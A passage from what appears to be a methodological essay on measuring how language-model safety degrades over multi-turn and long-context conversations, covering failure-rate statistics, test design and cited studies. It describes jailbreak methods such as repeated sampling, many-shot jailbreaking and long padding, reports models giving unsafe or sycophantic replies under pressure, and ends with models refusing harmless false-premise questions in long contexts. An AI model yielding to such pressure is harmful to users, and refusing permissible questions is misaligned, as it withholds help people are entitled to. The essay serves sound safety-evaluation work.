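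Two tests with the same average rate can therefore have different cumulative rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models under a range of settings. The single-reply success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Many requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance of success on each try, which made at least one success in 49 tries likely.

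Extra tries could account for the whole rise in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. By the same formula, if independent tries produced its four-turn rate of 62.9%, they could produce a rate of up to 92% after ten turns, more than the 80.0% it found.

Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way, so a judge that looks accurate on single replies can be badly wrong about conversations. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will record a failure for about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, even if every reply is safe.

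### Four rates from the same conversations

*TAF-MED*, the study of users who intend to treat themselves, kept all its conversations to the end, so it allows a direct comparison of the ways to count. Each of eight models went through the same 500 scenarios. The user's three messages were fixed in advance, so they didn't depend on the model's replies. The published counts give these rates:

| What the rate measures | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
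|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, all 4,000 conversations | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Conversations with at least one unsafe reply so far | 26.4% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| First unsafe reply, among conversations with none before | 26.4% | 53.8% | 16.5% |
| Unsafe replies, among the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply | 0% | 53.7% | 43.3% |

The top row is the per-turn rate, which measures how safe the model is at a given turn. It fell at turn 3 because more conversations stopped giving unsafe replies than started. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 returned to a safe reply at turn 3 and another 156 moved to an intermediate label for partial disclosure. Only 252 conversations became unsafe at turn 3, 225 of them for the first time.

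Cumulative failure rose over the same step because it adds those 225 new failures and does not subtract the 495 recoveries. This makes it the better measure of harm to the user, since a patient who got instructions for taking a drug at turn 2 still has them after a refusal at turn 3. But it measures change in the model poorly, because it would have risen at turn 3 even if the model had become almost perfectly safe.

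The third row shows the hazard, which is the chance of a first failure among conversations that have not yet failed. Its drop to 16.5% is partly due to selection, because the scenarios and models most prone to failure had left the group by then. The report later uses hazard models to correct for conversations that end early in usage logs.

The bottom row starts at zero because of how the group was chosen. *TAF-MED* reports that 61.4% of conversations with a safe first reply had an unsafe one later, which shows how little a safe first reply guarantees. That rate isn't comparable to the 26.4% at turn 1, because it combines two chances to fail and the 26.4% comes from one. The model's rate of unsafe replies rose 37 points from turn 1 to turn 2 (26.4% to 63.0%), not the 54 points that the bottom row suggests.

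Conditional rates can also mislead when used to rank models. Llama 4 Maverick gave at least one unsafe reply in 90.6% of its conversations and DeepSeek v4 Pro in 86.6%, yet Llama's conditional rate was slightly lower, at 79.5% against 81.9%. Llama's first reply was safe in only 219 of the 500 scenarios, compared with 371 for DeepSeek, so its conditional rate probably covers easier scenarios. The difference in conditional rates is within the margin of error, but a reader who saw only those rates would have no reason to think Llama was less safe.

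### Whether repetition explains the 71.6%

If nothing about the conversation mattered, three turns would be like asking the same question three times. With a 26.4% chance of an unsafe reply each time, the formula gives a 60% chance of at least one. That is an upper limit, because differences between scenarios and models lower the true figure. Applying the formula to each of the eight models separately and averaging the results lowers it to 57%. The true figure is probably far lower, because *TAF-MED* used temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it, and verdicts at that setting rarely change on a second run. Repetition therefore can't account for the observed 71.6%.

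This comparison works less well for individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in 97.2% of conversations, far above its ceiling of 59%. Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, at 35.6% and 90.6%, were just below their ceilings of 38% and 91%, so their cumulative rates alone do not rule out repetition. Their per-turn rates do rule it out, because repetition would leave each turn as safe as the one before. Grok's share of unsafe replies rose from 14.8% at turn 1 to 25.8% at turn 2, and Llama's rose from 55.0% to 83.4%.

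A remaining explanation for the rise in unsafe replies after turn 1 is that the follow-up messages were worded differently from the opening one. *TAF-MED* used seven types of follow-up. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the unsafe rate at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% for questions about getting medicine at a pharmacy to 79.9% for the type with the highest rate. The study didn't assign the types to scenarios at random, so some of that range may come from the medical cases themselves, but the range is large enough that wording could produce much of the rise. Some of these messages might have drawn an unsafe answer even as the first message of a new chat, if they had included the patient's symptoms and stated plan.

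The mix of follow-up types does not seem to explain the recovery at turn 3. If each type had kept its turn-2 rate, the mix used at turn 3 would have produced unsafe replies in about 54% of the conversations that began safely, the same as at turn 2, but the actual figure was 43%. The rates fell within most types, and the published results do not show why.

Judge errors probably do not account for the total either, because the automated judge missed more failures than it falsely reported. Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations and found at least one unsafe reply in 70.5% of them, compared with 66.0% for the judge.

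### Running the same number of fresh tries

Studies of attacks show how much the number of tries can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published result in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to setting one medical treatment's two-year survival rate against another's three-year rate.

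Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the test's limits. On the open-weight model Vicuna-7B, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one reply each, while a competing attack allowed up to 25 replies per request succeeded on 64%. When both were limited to five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and its competitor 16%. The competitor was also cut from five independent starting points to one, so the number of replies may not be the only cause. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *MT-JailBench* that, for attacks that run over several turns, limits on turns, retries and other search resources substantially change which attack ranks highest.

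Repeating a request can be enough to make it succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. None had succeeded with one reply per request. With 100 replies, half succeeded at least once according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal check by hand found about 42%. A cruder judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, partly because some replies were incoherent and contained no such phrase.

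Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each of 160 plain requests from a Llama 2 model at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The judges were not identical, and many of the 160 requests were too mild to count as harmful, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the attack's apparent advantage over a single plain request came from the number of tries.

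A multi-turn test therefore needs a control with the same number of single-turn tries. If a conversation gives the model ten chances to fail, the tester should also put the original request to it in ten new chats, with the same temperature, reply limit and judge. Retries within a turn count as tries too. The tester also has to keep results for each request, since averages do not show which requests would have failed anyway. The difference in cumulative failure between the conversations and the new chats measures what the multi-turn procedure adds beyond extra tries.

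That difference still includes the effect of any change in wording. To separate that effect, the tester can send each follow-up as the opening message of its own chat, rewritten to include the facts and intentions the user had stated earlier. For *TAF-MED*, this would mean three new chats per scenario and model, one for each of the user's messages. If about 72% of those sets of three contained an unsafe reply, the wording and the number of tries would be enough to explain the study's total. If the figure were closer to 30%, most of the failures would depend on the messages arriving in one conversation.

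## Run every test conversation to the same length

A tester who controls both sides of a conversation can keep it going whatever the model replies, and so can use a fixed panel, meaning the same set of conversations measured at every turn. Because no conversation ends early, the refusal rate plotted at each turn is the rate across all of them.

The tester should choose the last turn (the horizon) before seeing any results. Someone who chooses it afterwards can stop at the turn where the result looks worst. In *TAF-MED*, where unsafe replies peaked at turn 2, a two-turn test would have shown a rise of 37 points and a three-turn test a rise of 27.

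The conversation also has to continue after an unsafe reply. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations against three commercial models for up to ten turns and ended each one at the first successful attack. Three attacks succeeded at turn 1 and one at turn 2, so every later score comes from the 11 conversations where no attack succeeded. By turns 6 to 10, the replies in those conversations had settled into refusals, which Owiredu-Ashley reads as consistent with models consolidating their refusals under pressure. But if the other four conversations had continued and the models had kept complying, the attack success rate at turn 10 would have been 27% instead of the plotted zero.

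Other tests let the simulated user or the chatbot end the conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026), an evaluation of medical triage chatbots, allowed ten turns but stopped early if the chatbot passed the case to a clinician or the simulated user had no more questions. Its late turns therefore come mostly from cases that the chatbot had neither passed on nor settled.

A tester who scores only the last reply would miss any recovery earlier in the conversation. Scoring every reply lets the tester calculate the per-turn rate, cumulative failure and the hazard from the same conversations.

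Some conversations will end early anyway, because a server fails or a reply comes back empty. The tester should report how many remain at each turn and calculate how much the missing ones could change the result. Suppose 480 of 500 conversations reach turn 20, and 300 of those 480 replies are safe. The measured safety rate is 62.5%. The rate for all 500 must lie between 60%, if every missing reply would have been unsafe, and 64%, if every one would have been safe.

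A conversation can also reach full length after it has stopped testing the model. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) ran 466 medical conversations to turn 4 under several conditions. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages, and it declined to write 8% of them at turn 2, 32% at turn 3 and 54% at turn 4. The program sent these refusals to the tested model as if they came from the user. All 466 conversations reached turn 4, but only 215 had a valid user message there. Dropping the other 251 would reintroduce selection bias, because Sonnet 4.5 may have declined more often in the more dangerous conversations. A careful report therefore gives the number of valid user messages at each turn as well as the number of conversations.

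### Three models, two requests and 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis used a fixed panel to measure the steep decline described in the first section. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B on a request for specialized medical advice and another for dangerous information about weapons. They counted messages from both sides, starting with the opening request at depth 0, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

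For short conversations, they built complete branching trees. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, where each tree had 2,048 paths. They built ten trees for each model and request. The number of paths doubles with every message, so they could not extend the trees to depth 101. For long conversations, they instead sampled single paths, 50 for each of 50 random seeds, or 2,500 per model and request.

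| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. The safe rate fell by 39–57 points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 16–23 points over the next 45 replies.

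The starting rates are the least certain numbers in the table. Each tree contains only two first replies, so 85% means 17 safe replies out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The starting rates are the same in the results for long conversations, probably because they come from the same 20 replies. Even 62% is far above the 15% that Gemma reached, so this uncertainty couldn't explain the decline.

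The design rules out both survivorship bias and the effect of the extra tries that a long conversation allows, the latter because the table gives failure rates per turn rather than cumulative failure.

### What else changed during the conversations

The simulated user adapted its messages to the model's replies, so the model faced different messages at turn 40 than at turn 1. Sheoran and Hao's experiment with GPT-4.1-mini gives an idea of how much adaptation can matter. They tested the model with three kinds of user, and about 35% of its first replies were unsafe in each case. At turn 4, the unsafe share was 58.6% when the follow-ups were fixed in advance, 59.7% when a model reworded them in response to each reply but kept to the same plan, and 78.8% when the attacker could choose its approach freely. More than half of the largest rise therefore occurred without any adaptation, although the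 fixed follow-ups still differed from the opening question.

Another possible cause, and the one Salmani and Lewis favor, is the model's own earlier concessions. Testing this requires changing those replies while keeping the user's messages the same. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this for ordinary tasks such as math, coding and summarizing, in which the user revealed the instructions piece by piece. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the recorded user messages and had the same model write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is small, but the replaced replies contained ordinary mistakes and guesses, and concessions to a harmful request might have a larger influence.

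Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with complete instructions, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Both problems from the previous section affect this figure, because the conversations were chosen for a bad result and each had about six chances to improve. They therefore replayed some conversations with Qwen3-14B without edits, and found that editing improved scores more than rerunning alone.

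A single earlier message from the user can matter far more. *DailySafe* (2026) tested models on 60 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same final request, images and earlier replies, but one user message differed so that a danger was either present or absent. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 m and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 m or 2.00 m high. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3.3% of trials when the danger was present and 73.3% when it was absent. The figures for GPT-6 Sol were 17.2% and 85.0%. Here the history effect made the models safer, because they used what the user had said earlier.

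The judge could also have contributed to the decline that Salmani and Lewis found. They used only one safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, and a classifier that is given the whole conversation might rate a mild late reply as unsafe because of what came before it. They raise this possibility and mention comparing full-conversation scoring with single-turn scoring, but they report no figures from that comparison.

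Sheoran and Hao found that context can make a classifier misidentify the kind of risk in a message, though it usually still recognizes the message as harmful. They had GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation so far and name the kind of risk in the user's message. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, almost entirely because it confused one kind of risk with another. At any turn, it labeled only 1–7% of the harmful messages as harmless. A plain safe-or-unsafe label, like the one Salmani and Lewis used, may therefore stay more accurate over a conversation than a detailed one. Showing the judge only the current turn removes the effect of context, but the judge can then miss a reply such as "yes, double it", which is harmful only given what the user asked earlier.

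### When the user's messages get safer and the replies don't

Salmani and Lewis's main argument for a history effect is that the model's replies kept getting less safe while the simulated user's messages got safer. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the user became more explicit. It is also mildly reassuring about the judge, because a classifier that rated everything late in a hostile conversation as unsafe should have rated the user's later messages as unsafe too.

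However, the user's messages may have become safer because the replies became less safe. Once a model has begun to answer a harmful request, the user can ask it to continue, and a classifier will probably label that message as safe. The next reply is unsafe because "continue" refers to the harmful answer. This is a history effect in the broad sense, but the model may be no more likely to comply with a harmful request than when it first did so.

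The simulated user may also have stopped playing its role. Salmani and Lewis used the same model weights for the user and the assistant, so the safety training applied to both. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained single models to play attacker and defender, and found that the attacker sometimes refused in Llama models but not in Qwen models. Owiredu-Ashley describes attacker models that gradually abandoned their objective over long conversations. If something similar happened here, some of the late "safe" messages were refusals or digressions. The assistant's unsafe replies to these messages would then be harder to attribute to the messages themselves, but the test would no longer measure the effect of persistent pressure.

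Because the weights are open, researchers could largely determine why the late replies were unsafe by replaying the saved user messages with the model's earlier concessions replaced by refusals. If the late replies became safe, the concessions were responsible. Otherwise, the cause would be the user's messages or the length of the conversation.

### 2,500 conversations with the information of 160

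Conversations that share a request, a random seed or their opening messages tend to turn out alike. A tester who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the result. Let m be the number of conversations in each cluster and r the correlation between the scores of two conversations in the same cluster. For clusters of equal size, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent conversations by the factor

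1 + (m − 1)r.

Salmani and Lewis do not report r for their long conversations, which come in clusters of m = 50. If r is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and 2,500 conversations carry as much information as about 160 independent ones. If r is 0.05, they carry as much as about 725. If all 50 conversations in a cluster always had the same outcome, the 2,500 would carry as much as 50.

The decline remains clear with 160 independent conversations. The margin of error on GPT-OSS-20B's 28% safe rate for the medical request grows from about 2 points with 2,500 conversations to 7 with 160, which is still small compared with a fall of 62 points. But the difference between GPT-OSS-20B's 28% and Llama's 22% could easily be chance with 160 conversations, though it would look almost certain to be real with 2,500.

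Losses of this size occur in real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the clustering of questions by passage tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the questions. Researchers can make the same correction by averaging the scores within each cluster and treating the averages as the data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this calculation for tests that sample the same item repeatedly.

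A stricter limit is that Salmani and Lewis's 15,000 long conversations cover only two requests, and more seeds wouldn't show how the models respond to a third. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the average score, but even unlimited repeats remove only two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the tester happened to choose. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their study doesn't estimate how common the decline is across harmful requests. Another 5,000 conversations would be more informative if they covered 100 requests, with 50 conversations each, than if they were split between the same two.

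In a fixed panel, the same conversations supply the early and the late scores, so the tester can subtract one from the other within each conversation before averaging. This removes the part of the noise that comes from some requests being harder than others at every turn. Miller recommends this pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and the arithmetic is the same for comparing two turns.

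### Who writes the user's messages

A panel of fixed length still needs someone or something to write the user's side, and each method makes a different comparison possible.

| Source of the user's messages | What stays the same | What becomes unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every user message, for every model | The user ignores what the model says |
| Simulated user | The user's goal and instructions | The messages differ between models, and the user may be too cooperative or too persistent |
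| Replayed messages | The recorded user's words, and the earlier replies if the tester keeps them | The user may answer something the model never said |
| Fixed request at a random turn | The wording of the request | The request may have nothing to do with the conversation |

A fixed script gives the fairest comparison between models, but according to *SimulatorArena* (2025), prewritten user messages lead to unnatural, shallow conversations. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) instead plans the purpose of each user message in advance, for conversations of up to 12 messages, and has a model write each message to fit the conversation so far. The exact words vary, but the tester still knows which kind of message came at each point. Human raters judged 82.1% of the resulting messages natural and 2.6% unnatural.

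A simulated user responds to each reply, so two models that start with the same user soon face different messages. In Sheoran and Hao's tests with the same freely adapting attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe replies rose from 34.8% to 78.8% over four turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 31.8% to 4.1%. Claude pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn 1 and 38.8% at turn 4, which suggests that the attacker's persistence made it more careful. But the attacker also adapted to each model, so part of the gap could come from differences in the messages it sent them.

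In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) explain this problem for experiments in which people talk to chatbots. A researcher can randomly assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot, but the therapist may calm the exchange while the troll inflames it. Random assignment therefore measures the effect of being given that chatbot, but measuring the effect of the rudeness each person met requires further assumptions. In a safety test the roles are reversed, because the tester assigns a persistent user to every model, but the tester still can't assign the conversation that follows.

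Simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too uniform and rarely frustrated in a realistic way, which made the tested models look more successful than they were with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) argues for comparing whole collections of simulated and real conversations, because a set can be unrepresentative even if each conversation in it looks plausible. The user in Salmani and Lewis's test is unusually persistent, pressing a harmful request for 51 turns, so the result describes only that kind of user.

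Replaying recorded messages keeps real people's words in the test. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations that older ones had begun, and the first section gives the results for mental health. In a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. All three scored far better than the older Opus 4.1 in a separate test with a simulated user, so a model can do well in conversations it has from the start and still rarely correct course in one that another model began. However, Anthropic had not selected the replayed conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

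*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how much it matters that another model wrote the earlier replies. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and in others begun by GPT-5.4 itself. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the rates in the two sets differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the test software and the live product seem to have caused most of the larger forecasting errors, including one forecast that was 21 times too low. The method regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how the user would have reacted to the new model. It also draws its test points from all recorded user turns, and only long conversations supply late ones, so a plot of the results by turn would still suffer from selection bias.

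### Inserting the same request at a random turn

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) describes the depth of a conversation in usage logs as "an observed outcome, not an assigned treatment". A tester can assign the position of a request by drawing a turn number at random for each conversation before it starts and inserting the same request at that turn. Apart from the turns in between, conversations that receive the request at turn 20 then differ only by chance from those that receive it at turn 2. This method also needs a fixed length, because every conversation must be able to reach the turn drawn for it.

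Each conversation yields only one score this way, because the model's answer to the request changes the rest of the conversation. With 100 conversations at each of two positions and refusal rates of 90% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a 10-point fall is barely distinguishable from chance. The tester can measure the difference more precisely by copying a conversation and inserting the request at a different turn in each copy. Copying works because the model stores nothing between turns, and it makes the comparison paired.

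The tester can also vary what comes before the request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent each of 60 requests, word for word, either at the start of a chat or after an earlier exchange, with ten runs per condition for each model. The earlier message was a larger version of the request, a harmless question, or an unrelated request that the model was expected to refuse. Comparing the unrelated request with the larger version shows whether the earlier refusal has to concern the same subject to have the same effect. The model wrote its own earlier replies, so it may sometimes have answered where the design called for a refusal. Removing those runs would again select conversations by the model's behavior. If they are kept, the study measures the effect of sending the earlier message, whatever the model replied.

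### A matched pilot with 12 turns

In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues combined a fixed length with matching. They ran each of nine simulated users, all holding unsupported beliefs, through three 12-turn conversations. One conversation included repeated prompts intended to keep the model grounded, one gave the model a safety-minded persona at the start, and one had no intervention. Two GPT models scored how far the tested model endorsed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

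The repeated prompts lowered the score by an average of 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Liu and colleagues found no difference between the repeated prompts and the single instruction at the start, but the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.18 points, so either could still have a small advantage.

The test treats each of the nine simulated users as one data point to account for the clustering. If the repeated prompts had no effect, each user's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns of signs. Four of these produce an average difference at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 4/512, or about 0.0078. Nine simulated users still provide limited evidence about real users.

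Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts from the transcripts so that the judges would not know which condition each conversation came from. But a simple classifier could still identify the condition from the model's replies in 15 of 27 cases, where guessing would give nine, so the judges might have picked up the same clues.

The pilot also gave each conversation a single score, so it can show that one way of handling a 12-turn conversation led to less endorsement than another, but not that endorsement increased between turn 1 and turn 12. Scoring all 12 replies in the nine conversations without an intervention would have tested for the decline named in the title.

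## Separate the length of the context from what it says

A fixed panel removes the effect of early endings, but other things still change from one turn to the next. The turn number goes up, and the model has more text to read. The system prompt is usually at the start, so it gets further from the latest message. If a turn adds 400 tokens on average, about 16,000 tokens separate the two at turn 41. The content also changes as the user presses and the model concedes or refuses. Any of these changes could explain a lower refusal rate at turn 41.

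In Salmani and Lewis's test, they all happened together. The data contain no long conversations made up of a few long turns and none filled with harmless talk, so no statistical adjustment could separate their effects. An experimenter has to create such conversations.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester varies each factor separately and runs every combination. The example below uses 16,000 tokens of preceding text.

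| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a difference in refusals measures |
|---|---|---|
| No preceding text, or filler | The request | Length effect of the amount of text |
| Filler, or real conversation | Tokens, number of turns, place of the request | History effect |
| 8 turns of 2,000 tokens, or 80 turns of 200 | Tokens, kind of text | Effect of the number of turns |
| Request after the text, or before it | The text | Length effect of the request's position |
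| System prompt at the start, or just before the request | Everything else | Effect of distance from the system prompt |

Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests sent alone, 86% after filler text and 60% after a real conversation of the same length. Length accounts for 4 points of the drop and the conversation's content for the other 26. A tester who ran only the first and last conditions would see a 30-point drop and could not tell how much each cause contributed.

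The last four rows of the table give 16 combinations. Running them all shows whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, distance from the system prompt might matter only when the conversation has been pushing the model away from the prompt's instructions. Testing 100 requests in every combination, and once alone as a baseline, takes 1,700 replies.

The request's position is the hardest factor to vary, because in a live chat the model answers a request as soon as it arrives. To put the request before the text, the tester has to send both in one message. The version with the request last must also be sent as one message.

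Filler is never completely neutral. A long series of harmless questions and answers still shows an assistant that answers everything. Random words are unlike most of the model's training text, and descriptions of other tasks compete with the request for the model's attention. Testing two or more kinds of filler shows whether a result depends on the kind used.

In tests of this kind, the experimenter supplies all the earlier text and collects one reply from the model. No user can leave, so survivorship bias does not cause the effects.

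### Many examples in a single prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), an early study of long prompts, tested an attack that places many invented exchanges before a harmful request. In each exchange, an assistant complies with a similar request. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On requests for help with malicious acts, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

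They also measured how probable a given harmful reply was after n examples, and found the relation

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left side gets smaller as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is the level the curve approaches with unlimited examples. If K were zero and α were 0.3, each doubling of n would lower the left side by 19%. Tasks unrelated to safety followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the model learns compliance from the examples much as it learns any other task.

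This relation can't separate the number of examples from the length of the text. If each example takes up about ℓ tokens, then n examples make a text of L = nℓ tokens, and

C × n^(−α) = (C × ℓ^α) × L^(−α).

A power law in the number of examples is therefore also a power law in length, with the same α.

Anil and colleagues got better evidence about content by changing the subject of the examples. When the final request concerned deception, examples that were all about discrimination failed. Examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. So similar numbers of examples had very different effects depending on their content.

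Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the number of examples from the length of the context. They filled contexts of 128K tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, so 128 examples took up the whole context when the examples were longest and only about 8,000 tokens when they were shortest. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, attack success followed context length more closely than the number of examples.

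The content of the examples also made little difference. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models, where meaningless filler also worked at least as well as harmful examples.

When instructions pressed the model to comply, success peaked at context lengths of 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A tester who compared only the early peak with the middle of the range would conclude that long contexts make models safer.

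Kim and colleagues used 50 requests that models had refused when given a neutral instruction and no examples. Regression to the mean could therefore produce some of the initial rise in compliance, but it cannot explain the later fall and rebound. It also affects every kind of filler equally.

### Why the two studies disagree

The examples may differ. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may depend on showing the model harmful material it has not seen before.

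Safety training may also have changed which content works. Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 to resist this kind of attack. When Kim and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without instruction training, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as Anil and colleagues' results would predict. The trained version resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Training against harmful examples could have removed much of the effect of content but left the effect of length.

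For ordinary conversations, the difference in instructions probably matters most. Under the neutral instruction, the models in Kim and colleagues' study largely resisted, and compliance rose mainly near the maximum length. All the comparisons between kinds of filler used a malicious instruction. They measure how filler affects a model that someone is already pressing to comply, so they are weak evidence that length alone makes a model less likely to refuse in a normal chat. The malicious instruction also came at the start of the prompt, so more filler put it further from the request, which might explain why attacks succeeded less often in the middle of the length range.

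*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested content and instructions together on newer models, including versions of Gemini and Grok. It placed documents with harmful advice before unrelated questions and measured how often the answers were harmful. When the prompt told the model to imitate harmful financial documents, 54.3% of answers were harmful. With harmless documents within two words of the same length, none of the answers were. Harmful documents also had no effect in the main financial test when the prompt introduced them neutrally.

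This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' because the two tests measure different things. Filler only needs to weaken the refusal when the request is already harmful. If the question is harmless, the harm has to come from the preceding text, and meaningless filler contains none. A chat can go wrong in either way, since a user may repeat a dangerous request until the model complies, or the model may begin to encourage a delusion that nobody asked it to support.

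### When a refusal means that the model has lost the task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They used 44 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts, with detailed instructions to make the tasks themselves easy. They then padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens, or up to 800,000 for one model.

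With 200,000 random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. The 10% figure comes from the abstract, but in the results section Hadeliya and colleagues describe the rate as "half as high" as before, which would be about 40%. Either way, the two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions.

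As the context grew, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Judged by refusals alone, GPT-4.1-nano became safer and Grok less safe. But although Grok refused fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, it could no longer carry them out.

A simple formula shows how lost ability can move the refusal rate in either direction. Let u be the share of prompts in which the model still understands the task, and s the share of those that it refuses for safety reasons. When it doesn't understand the task, let d be the share of replies that a judge labels as refusals, such as "I can't help with that". The measured refusal rate is

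u × s + (1 − u) × d.

Suppose a model refuses 5% of the tasks it understands. If it loses track of 40% of tasks and declines to continue in 90% of those cases, its refusal rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 90% = 39%. Suppose another model refuses 80% of the tasks it understands. If at 200,000 tokens it understands only one task in eight and produces irrelevant text for the rest, its measured refusal rate is 10%. Both models still refuse the same share of the harmful tasks they understand. These numbers are invented but close to the published changes.

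Hadeliya and colleagues likewise suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They also found a few cases in which an agent refused only after starting the task, when it might already have done part of the harm.

A tester can detect lost ability by running harmless tasks with the same padding and reporting harmful completions separately from refusals. Fewer refusals and more completed harmful tasks would indicate a loss of safety. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this pattern. Its score on harmless tasks fell by only 10 points with padding, and between 0 and 50,000 tokens it refused slightly fewer harmful tasks and completed slightly more of them. Its refusal rate jumped near its maximum context length.

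The position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast got worse more slowly when the padding came before the task description, which put the task just before the model's reply. The newest request in a normal chat is also just before the reply, so results from padding placed after the task may overstate how much length affects the response to a new request. Those results are more relevant to an instruction the user gave many turns ago.

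### Refusals where there is nothing to refuse

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran a harmless version of this test on newer models. A program generated a long text about fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. The models were then asked questions about it, some of which contained a false premise, such as a wrong diameter for a star. A good answer corrects the mistake. The table gives the share of these questions that each model refused to answer, by the approximate length of the text in tokens.

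| Model | 2K | 64K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested |
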